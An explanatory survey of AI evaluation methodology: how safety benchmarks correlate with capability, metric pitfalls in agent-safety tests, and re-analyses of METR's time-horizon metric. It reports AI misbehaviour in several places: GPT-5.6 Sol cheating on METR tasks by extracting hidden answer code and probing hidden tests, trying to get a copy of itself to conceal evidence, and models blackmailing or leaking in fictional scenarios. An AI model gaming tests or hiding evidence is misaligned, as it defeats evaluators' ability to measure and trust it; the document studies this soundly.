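Even with a perfect judge, a safety score can mean different things for a weak and a strong model, because an agent can look safe either by declining a harmful task or by trying and failing. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.89 out of 1 for safety on AgentHarm and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.77, which put both among the four safest of 18 models. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o3-mini came first and Llama second to last.

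The AgentHarm score depends on how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt scores the same as a refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this Llama model with tools on requests from the same benchmark, and it refused fewer than 10% of them once the prompt told it to act. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that much of Llama's high score comes from failing at harmful tasks rather than refusing them.

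Unusable outputs cause a similar problem. InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection by hiding instructions in a tool's output. Llama-3.1-8B gave a usable output in only 116 of 300 cases. In those cases it resisted 32% of attacks, the third-lowest figure among 22 models. Counting every unusable output as safe raises its score to 74%, above Gemini 2.5 Flash, while counting them all as successful attacks lowers it to 12%. All of o3-mini's outputs were usable, so its score is 87% either way.

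### Separating safety from capability

To find out how far a safety score depends on capability, researchers test many models on both and compare the two rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of +1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

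A safety score may also seem to predict some other outcome, such as resistance to jailbreaks, only because capable models do well on both. Researchers can adjust for this with a partial correlation:

r(S,O | C) = (r(S,O) − r(S,C) × r(O,C)) / √((1 − r(S,C)²) × (1 − r(O,C)²))

If a safety score and an outcome correlate at 0.50, and each correlates at 0.70 with capability, their correlation after adjusting for capability is only 0.02.

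### "Safetywashing" and later work

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, introduced this approach to safety benchmarks. They gave 26 chat models 12 capability tests and reduced the results to one capability score, using the weighted sum along which the models differed most. That sum captured 71% of the variation. They then correlated it with the models' results on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always means safer:

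| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as rated by a language model | +0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts that get round safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
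| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as closely tied to general capability as a typical capability test. About half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A developer could train a larger model and present its better TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

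A safety metric can correlate with capability because of its formula. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and always states 90% confidence, while another answers 60% correctly and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they get different Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It is 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.24 for the other. When a model always states the same confidence, the score equals its squared calibration error plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy), and this second term shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between the Brier score and accuracy, but only 0.201 for a measure of calibration error alone.

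They also tentatively suggested that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour do not. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous tools, fits that suggestion. Its safety scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with LMArena Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers. However, Ren and colleagues had treated an earlier version of that rating as an alignment benchmark, so its use as a measure of capability is debatable.

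Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. It covered 53 models and 56 benchmarks, of which they kept the 48 with usable rankings. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability rankings than to one another. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released later, so they are not limited to the older models in *Safetywashing*.

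One of their examples is BBQ, the bias test that Gringras used in his scaffold experiments. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may have reasoned badly. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so buyers may be treating a reasoning score as evidence of fairness.

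### One set of answers, several metrics

Wang and colleagues examined four agent-safety benchmarks, using up to 22 models that nine organisations released in 2024–25. Two of the benchmarks were AgentHarm and InjecAgent. In the third, R-Judge, a model reads saved records of agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. The fourth, AgentDojo, tests resistance to hidden instructions, like InjecAgent, but only five models have results on it. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA.

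R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision, the share of a model's "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Let p be the share of records in the test that are unsafe. A program that labels every record "unsafe" without reading any catches all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1. A share p of its labels is correct, so its precision is p. Its score is therefore:

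F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

In an invented example, a cautious model catches 40% of the unsafe records and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Its precision is 0.90, but its F1 is only 0.55. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe and harmless records classified correctly, ranks the two more sensibly, with the model at 0.675 and the program at 0.5.

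A buyer who compared only F1 scores would rate Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini about equally, although they treat harmless records very differently. The published figures imply that Llama-3.1-8B labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe, along with almost all of the unsafe ones, which gives an F1 of about 0.70. o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records, and its F1 was 0.702. F1 also depends on the mix of records. A program that labels every record unsafe would score 0.95 if 90% of them were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were.

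The choice of metric also decides whether R-Judge appears to measure capability. These are the correlations for 20 models:

| R-Judge metric | With MMLU | With GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Recall (unsafe records caught) | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Specificity (harmless records recognised) | +0.16 | +0.07 |

R-Judge appears largely to track general knowledge when models' answers are scored by balanced accuracy, but hardly at all when the same answers are scored by specificity. A model can get a high specificity by rarely answering "unsafe", which takes no skill, whereas a high balanced accuracy requires telling safe records from unsafe ones. When Wang and colleagues left out each developer's models in turn, the correlation with MMLU stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 for balanced accuracy and between 0.04 and 0.32 for specificity, so the contrast doesn't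 depend on any one developer.

### Seven models and eighteen

In the audit, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of +0.02 across 18 models. Earlier, with seven models, the correlation was −0.64, and it looked as if models that were better at recognising harmless activity were also more willing to carry out harmful tasks.

Correlations like the first one often arise by chance in small panels. If two rankings are unrelated, the standard deviation of ρ is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. The value of −0.64 from seven models is therefore only about 1.6 standard deviations from zero. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between specificity and MMLU had similarly fallen from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

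The audit still covers only eighteen models, and its +0.02 result shifts to between −0.22 and +0.39 depending on which developer is left out. It therefore doesn't rule out a modest trade-off either.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether, after adjusting for capability, the safety scores predicted behaviour in other tests. The AgentHarm safety score had an adjusted correlation of +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is good evidence that AgentHarm measures such compliance, but weak evidence that it measures safety in general. None of the safety scores had a detectable link with success at ordinary customer-service tasks.

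The measured correlation between capability and safety depended on which models were included. Among 21 models, the correlation was −0.44, with more capable models more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. With newer models added, for a total of 40, the correlation was −0.16. These estimates are uncertain enough that the underlying relation may not have changed.

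### When benchmarks disagree

In the same audit, the correlation was +0.30 between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The choice of test items is unlikely to explain these results, because when Wang and colleagues split each of these benchmarks into random halves, the halves ranked the models almost identically.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, report even less agreement between benchmarks on how 12 newer models rank. They compared AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which measures whether agents break rules to meet their targets. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 when four rankings are random. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules least often on ODCV-Bench (12%) but had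 an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 broke rules most often (67%) and had the lowest attack success rate on AgentDojo (40%).

The AgentDojo figures may be inverted. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have attack success rates of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test whether agents obey hidden instructions. Li and colleagues calculate attack success as 1 minus AgentDojo's "security" score, which would reverse the scale if that score already counted successful attacks. They attribute the 100% rates to capable agents that follow every instruction, and they point out that AgentDojo's subject areas mostly give similar rankings, but the areas would agree just as well if the scale were reversed.

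The result depends on the direction of the AgentDojo column. Recomputing W from the published scores of the 11 models with complete data, with tied models sharing a rank, gives about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to about 0.56, and a value that high would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Until someone checks the column's direction, the study is weak evidence that agent benchmarks disagree. The rankings in Wang and colleagues' audit are better evidence.

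Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing can rank models differently. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by their stated subject and found that capability benchmarks in the same group usually ranked models similarly. For benchmarks on refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, correlations within a group were often close to zero or negative. Differences in how benchmarks collect and score answers explained part of this. A shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did, which fits Gringras's finding that answer options can change which model looks least sycophantic.

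Two benchmarks that disagree may both be valid for their own purposes, but one can't be used in place of the other. R-Judge and AgentHarm test different behaviours, and even measures of a single property need not agree. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It combines five signs that don't need to correlate, and bias or privacy may likewise consist of several loosely related properties.

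### What the correlations leave open

A panel of 20 models contains less information than 20 independent observations, because models from one developer often share training data and safety methods. In the expanded panel, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was +0.71 among five Anthropic models and −1.00 among four Mistral models. These figures come from very few models, but changing the share of models from each company could easily change the overall result. Desai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated intervals by resampling whole groups of related models, which usually produces wider intervals.

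Small panels also miss real effects. With 18 models, Wang and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was at least about 0.62. They found no link between safety scores and task success, but a moderate one could still exist. The adjustment is also incomplete, because MMLU and GPQA mainly test knowledge rather than planning or tool use.

A safety metric may also correlate with capability because greater capability can make a model safer. A model that understands chemistry better, for example, may be better at noticing that a request concerns a weapon. Adjusting for capability would remove that improvement from the comparison, so whether to adjust depends on the question. A company choosing a chatbot cares how the product behaves and should use the unadjusted result, while a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method adds safety has to separate the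 method's effect from that of a stronger model. The most direct way is to apply the method to one model and compare the result with the original, although Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often abandon such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies and argue that misleading benchmark scores and failures of safety training both follow the pattern of Goodhart's law. After examining public evidence on ten models, they argue for reporting capability, robustness of behaviour and openness about governance separately. This lets readers see when a model's safety score has risen only in step with its capability, but the examination was exploratory and can't show that separate reporting leads to better decisions.

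### Minimum standards

A metric that tracks capability can still serve as a minimum standard. If a health chatbot must avoid common misconceptions in 95% of its answers, its users benefit whether the developer got there through safety training or by building a larger model. Ren and colleagues distinguish between using benchmarks to set up a competition between developers and using them to provide diagnostic information that can guide policy. Their criticism applies mainly to the competition. WMDP, an example of the diagnostic use, tracks capability very closely, but a model that can't answer its questions probably lacks some of the knowledge an attacker would want.

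This defence has limits. Passing such a standard doesn't show that a developer's safety work achieved anything. The required score also has to be well above what a program would get by giving the same answer every time. With an F1 requirement of 0.69 on R-Judge, for example, a program that calls everything unsafe would pass, while five models that do better than guessing would fail. The standard may also have to rise as models become more capable, because each failure can do more harm.

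Developers may also draw conclusions from the metric that it can't support. BBQ includes questions whose passages contain the answer, as a comparison for its ambiguous questions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues found that scores on the answerable questions had a correlation of +0.77 with capability, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous ones. They report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on the answerable questions as a safety metric.

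### Ceilings

As models improve, most of them may score near the top of a safety benchmark, which can then no longer rank them. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests fails twice as often as one that refuses 99%, but testers need about 1,100 prompts per model to tell them apart at the usual 95% confidence level. They need only about 140 prompts per model to distinguish refusal rates of 70% and 80%.

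Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score reached by any model. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with its standard error, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. That count depends heavily on their decision to treat a test with n items as if it had only √n, which they made to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. On a test with 1,000 items, scores of 95% and 90% are more than four standard errors apart by the ordinary calculation, but less than one apart by theirs. Using the real number of items leaves the order of the benchmarks much the same, but only 18% of them stay in the same saturation category.

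InjecAgent is a recent example from safety testing. Among the 2024–25 models in the audit by Wang and colleagues, resistance to its attacks ranged from 17% to 99%. Li and colleagues found that its basic attacks almost never worked on most of their newer models, so they switched to a stronger version. Even then, ten of the 12 models had an attack success rate of zero. Llama 4 Maverick was still clearly much more vulnerable, at 42%, but the ten models at zero couldn't be ranked. A model with zero successes in 50 attempts may still be vulnerable, because its true rate could be as high as 7%, or 70 in every 1,000 attacks.

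Ceiling effects can also hide relationships between metrics. Wang and colleagues first measured jailbreak resistance with a single role-play prompt. On that measure, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the adjusted correlation with AgentHarm was +0.50. When they averaged over three jailbreak prompts, no model was at the ceiling and the correlation rose to +0.72.

Saturation matters less when a test sets a minimum standard than when it ranks models, because a saturated test can still catch a model that falls far below the rest. Akhtar and colleagues add that if the benchmark was valid, saturation may simply mean that models have solved the task. That conclusion is risky for safety tests, because attackers can change their methods after the benchmark is finished. Adding harder attacks restores the differences between models' scores but also changes what the scores mean, so a fall from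 99% to 80% may reflect the new attacks alone. Testers have to run the old models on the new version as well to find out whether it does. METR faces a related problem with its time horizons, because the newest models can complete most of the tasks in its suite.

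## Re-analyses of METR's time horizon

Few capability metrics have had as much public influence as METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting the chart. It also quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the metric the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR publishes its data and code, and several outsiders have used them to recompute the metric under other assumptions.

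### From task results to hours

METR introduced the metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those. An AI agent attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

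METR assumes that the chance of success falls with task length along an S-shaped curve:

p = σ(b × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task and p the agent's chance of completing it. The fit finds the two numbers, h and b, that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time gives:

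80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

Suppose one agent has h = 12 hours and b = 0.6, and another has h = 9 hours and b = 1. The first has the longer 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours, compared with 2.25 hours for the second. A company that needs reliable results would therefore do better with the second agent.

Real horizons can diverge in the same way. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. These two figures imply a slope of about 0.58, but both come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, points out that doing better on the hardest tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon,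 because it makes the fitted curve shallower.

A system with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks near GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If repeated attempts were independent, all of a system's attempts at a task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and the precision of a horizon depends mainly on the number of different tasks in the suite.

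### Claude Opus 4.6 under other assumptions

In March 2026, METR published a sensitivity analysis of its time horizon metric. The analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes.

The analysis followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's fit. Until March 3, the fit included a penalty on steep slopes (a form of regularization), which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

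The slope has such a large effect because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results show where a strong agent's success falls below 50%. For example, a curve that passes through 65% at four hours reaches 50% at about 7.4 hours with a slope of 1, but at about 11.2 hours with a slope of 0.6.

Failures on very easy tasks can therefore lengthen the 50% horizon. Of the two hypothetical agents above, the one with the steep curve should fail a one-minute task about once in 540 attempts, and the one with the shallow curve about once in 53. If a real agent fails such tasks once in 50 attempts, perhaps because of careless slips, the shallow curve fits its record much better. METR tested this by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost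 doubled, to over two hours.

METR then tried 11 other ways to fit the results. Some allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, some give all models the same slope, and some assume no particular shape for the curve. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the fits by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. Using a shared slope gave the best predictions, but several other methods, including the existing one, came close. With a shared slope, METR's published adjustments imply a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6.

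The choice of tasks also affected the estimates. Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Using only the private tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. If so, the 40% fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon.

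The hardest problem is uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. In such data, the lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

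METR couldn't remove the noise in its data, so it added more, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but the extrapolation is very uncertain. Adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, and METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

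METR also combined these changes. The table uses its results to give 50% horizons for Opus 4.6, in hours. Horizons marked "about" are calculated from METR's adjusted values and percentage changes.

| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks | All tasks, adjusted for noise | Private tasks, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model | 12.0 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, shared slope | about 8.4 | about 5.8 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
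| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | about 11.2 | about 7.5 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

All the alternative estimates are lower than the published figure, and the lowest is less than half of it. The choice of curve matters much less after the adjustment for noise, when the three fits to all tasks differ by only about an hour. Adding up the effects of the separate changes would therefore overstate their combined effect. Leaving out the public tasks still makes a clear difference in every row.

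METR concludes that reasonable analysis choices mostly give estimates within its published 95% intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction and further for the strongest models. This supports the intervals, but not the single estimate that most people quote. The intervals also allow for error in both directions, while nearly all the alternatives METR tested gave a lower 50% horizon.

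### Changing the tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Its confidence intervals account for this by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts. The January 2026 expansion of the task suite tests the effect of task choice more directly. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, including some that were confusing or easy to cheat on. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only 11%, from 289 minutes to 320.

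METR changed its evaluation software at the same time as its tasks, but it ran some models on both the old and new software to separate the effects. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, while o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizons with either software. METR therefore attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

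The new suite has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14. This narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, lowering its upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, so the tasks that matter most for the strongest models have the least reliable lengths. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

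### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

A month later, a scoring choice had a much larger effect than any of these changes. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also submitted intermediate answers containing code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests.

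METR normally counts detected cheating as a failure, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts with detected cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

A hypothetical example shows why the rule can matter so much. Suppose an agent honestly completes 50% of its attempts at 12-hour tasks, and its slope stays at 0.6. The table compares its horizon when it cheats in 3% of attempts and when it cheats in 30%. The remaining attempts count as ordinary failures.

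| Treatment of detected cheating | Invented agent, 3% cheating | Invented agent, 30% cheating | METR's estimate for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 12 hours | 12 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 13 hours | 55 hours | 71 hours |
| Success | 15 hours | 121 hours | Over 270 hours |

The rule for scoring cheated attempts matters little if the agent cheats in 3% of attempts. At 30%, counting those attempts as successes raises the success rate at 12 hours from 50% to 80%, and a shallow curve then falls back to 50% only at much longer task lengths. METR's suite has no tasks long enough to check whether the success rate really falls to 50% there. The problem is worse if the agent cheats mostly on long tasks, because discarding the cheated attempts left METR with no data for several of them. A few doubtful results would move an older model's one-hour horizon much less, because the suite has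 many tasks both shorter and longer than an hour.

None of the three rules gives the horizon Sol would have had without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes Sol could not have solved those tasks properly, which may be too pessimistic. Counting it as success credits Sol for finding answers where it shouldn't have looked. Discarding attempts that involved cheating assumes the remaining ones are representative, which is unlikely if agents cheat more on hard tasks. For a customer who wants working software, counting cheating as failure is the most sensible choice. Someone worried about agents breaking out of restrictions should look at the cheating itself, because finding a hidden test suite is also a capability.

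METR still judged, from the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. This is plausible, but the trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, because a jump is by definition a break in the trend. The judgment therefore depends mostly on the benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI, the company being evaluated.

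### What agents' logs add

METR found the cheating by reading the agents' logs, which record what they did step by step. A program that checks only the final answer passes both an agent that solved the task and one that copied the hidden answer. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to rescore them.

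Reviewing logs can also raise a score. METR checks whether an agent had enough tokens (the units of text that a model processes), since one that ran out might have succeeded with more. It also looks for broken tasks and software faults, which would make an agent appear less capable than it is.

However, log analysis adds measurement error. In the invented example with 30% cheating, suppose reviewers miss a third of the cheated attempts and count them as successes. The measured success rate at 12 hours rises from 50% to 60%, and the horizon almost doubles, to about 24 hours. Even METR's strictest estimate for Sol could therefore be too high if reviewers missed some cheating. As with any judge, an evaluator would need to test the reviewers on runs where it is already known whether the model cheated to estimate how often they are wrong.

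METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task can also influence how much a model cheats, so an evaluator could lower the cheating rate by stating the rules more clearly. A lower rate in a later model could also mean that the model has learned to hide its cheating. METR raises this worry about misbehaviour in general, after incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR had access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting. It praised OpenAI for not training against that text, a choice that reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions.

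### Why the trend holds up better

The METR author who warned about the 80% horizon says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He argues that this uncertainty matters little for the paper's main purpose, which was to estimate how fast horizons grow over the long run. On the original suite, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

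The mathematics supports him. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon halves, but the doubling time stays the same. Errors that grow with task length change the doubling time, but not by much over a long period. Suppose METR measures a rise in the horizon from two seconds to eight hours, which is almost 14 doublings, but the eight-hour tasks actually take four hours. The true number of doublings is then almost 13, so the doubling time is about 8% longer.

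The same error is serious over a short period. A measured rise in the time horizon from one hour to eight is three doublings, but if the eight-hour tasks actually take four hours, the horizon doubled only twice and the doubling time is 50% longer. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most long tasks have no measured human times.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside re-analysis, reached a similar conclusion. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less stable. They would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as people usually differ from one another. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons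 by 28–47%.

That last result is in the opposite direction from METR's noise adjustment. METR had ignored failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But if someone gives up on a task after ten hours, the task may well take longer than that, and leaving the attempt out makes the task look shorter. Applying only one of the two corrections would therefore mislead readers about which way the published horizons are biased. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

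The doubling time is stable under these changes, but it still varies with the period measured and, for recent models, with the task suite. Since 2019, it is about 196 days on both METR's old and new suites, although both estimates use the old suite's results for the earliest models. Since 2024, it is 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one. Growth may have accelerated, but the 89-day figure depends on few models and on long tasks whose lengths are uncertain.

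Forecasts are very sensitive to the assumed doubling time. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of full-time work, is 3.8 doublings away. Getting there would take about two years at 196 days per doubling and about 11 months at 89 days. Starting from the private-task figure of 7.2 hours adds only two to five months, so the growth rate matters more to a forecast than the exact current horizon. A different pattern of growth would matter even more. In the AI Futures Project's model, one assumption about how quickly growth speeds up can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

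### Equal steps in time and difficulty

A steady rise in the time horizon also doesn't mean that ability rises in equal steps. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible function that can only rise or stay level:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log t)

Here a is the AI's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. The re-analysis found that f is close to a straight line for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is therefore only slightly harder for AI systems than a two-minute one, and a small gain in ability can be enough for a model to progress from one to the other. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

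On tasks held out from the fit, their two models had better average scores than a shared-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures. The horizon estimates changed most for systems with horizons of 2–15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's published intervals. Current models have much longer horizons, so the correction mostly affects the earlier part of the trend.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's estimated ability, rescaled, the points almost coincided with METR's original horizons. They suggest that METR's method may measure ability well even where it measures time poorly. But they see no reason why longer tasks should continue to follow the straight line. If difficulty barely rises between, say, 50-hour and 500-hour tasks, horizons could shoot up with little real progress. Horizons could also stall while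 models continue to improve, if difficulty rises steeply over some range of task lengths.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

The strongest objections concern the use of the metric outside METR's suite. A METR author says that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The suite's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Their lengths are based on the times of people with no prior knowledge of the project, and an experienced employee would often finish the same work sooner.

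In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's benchmark with tasks inside AI companies. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after correcting OpenAI's data for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, since the last 80% horizon METR measured in his account, four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Naam acknowledges that the companies also measure task length differently, but his comparison is still good evidence that a benchmark horizon doesn't transfer directly to research work.

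His claim that real progress is also much slower depends more on the choice of metric. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's curve, fitted to these two pairs of numbers with each group placed at its geometric midpoint, gives the following rough horizons:

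| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates, while the 80% horizon barely changes. The 80% figures are much less reliable, because they extrapolate to tasks far shorter than two hours, the shortest length in these data. Still, the same success rates can suggest rapid progress or near-stagnation, depending on which horizon someone plots. Success also varied by type of work, with OpenAI's agents succeeding on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

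### The November 2026 update

METR has since tried to extend its measurements, with an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and a broader update in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, covers public models' abilities in AI research and development. Its full title describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

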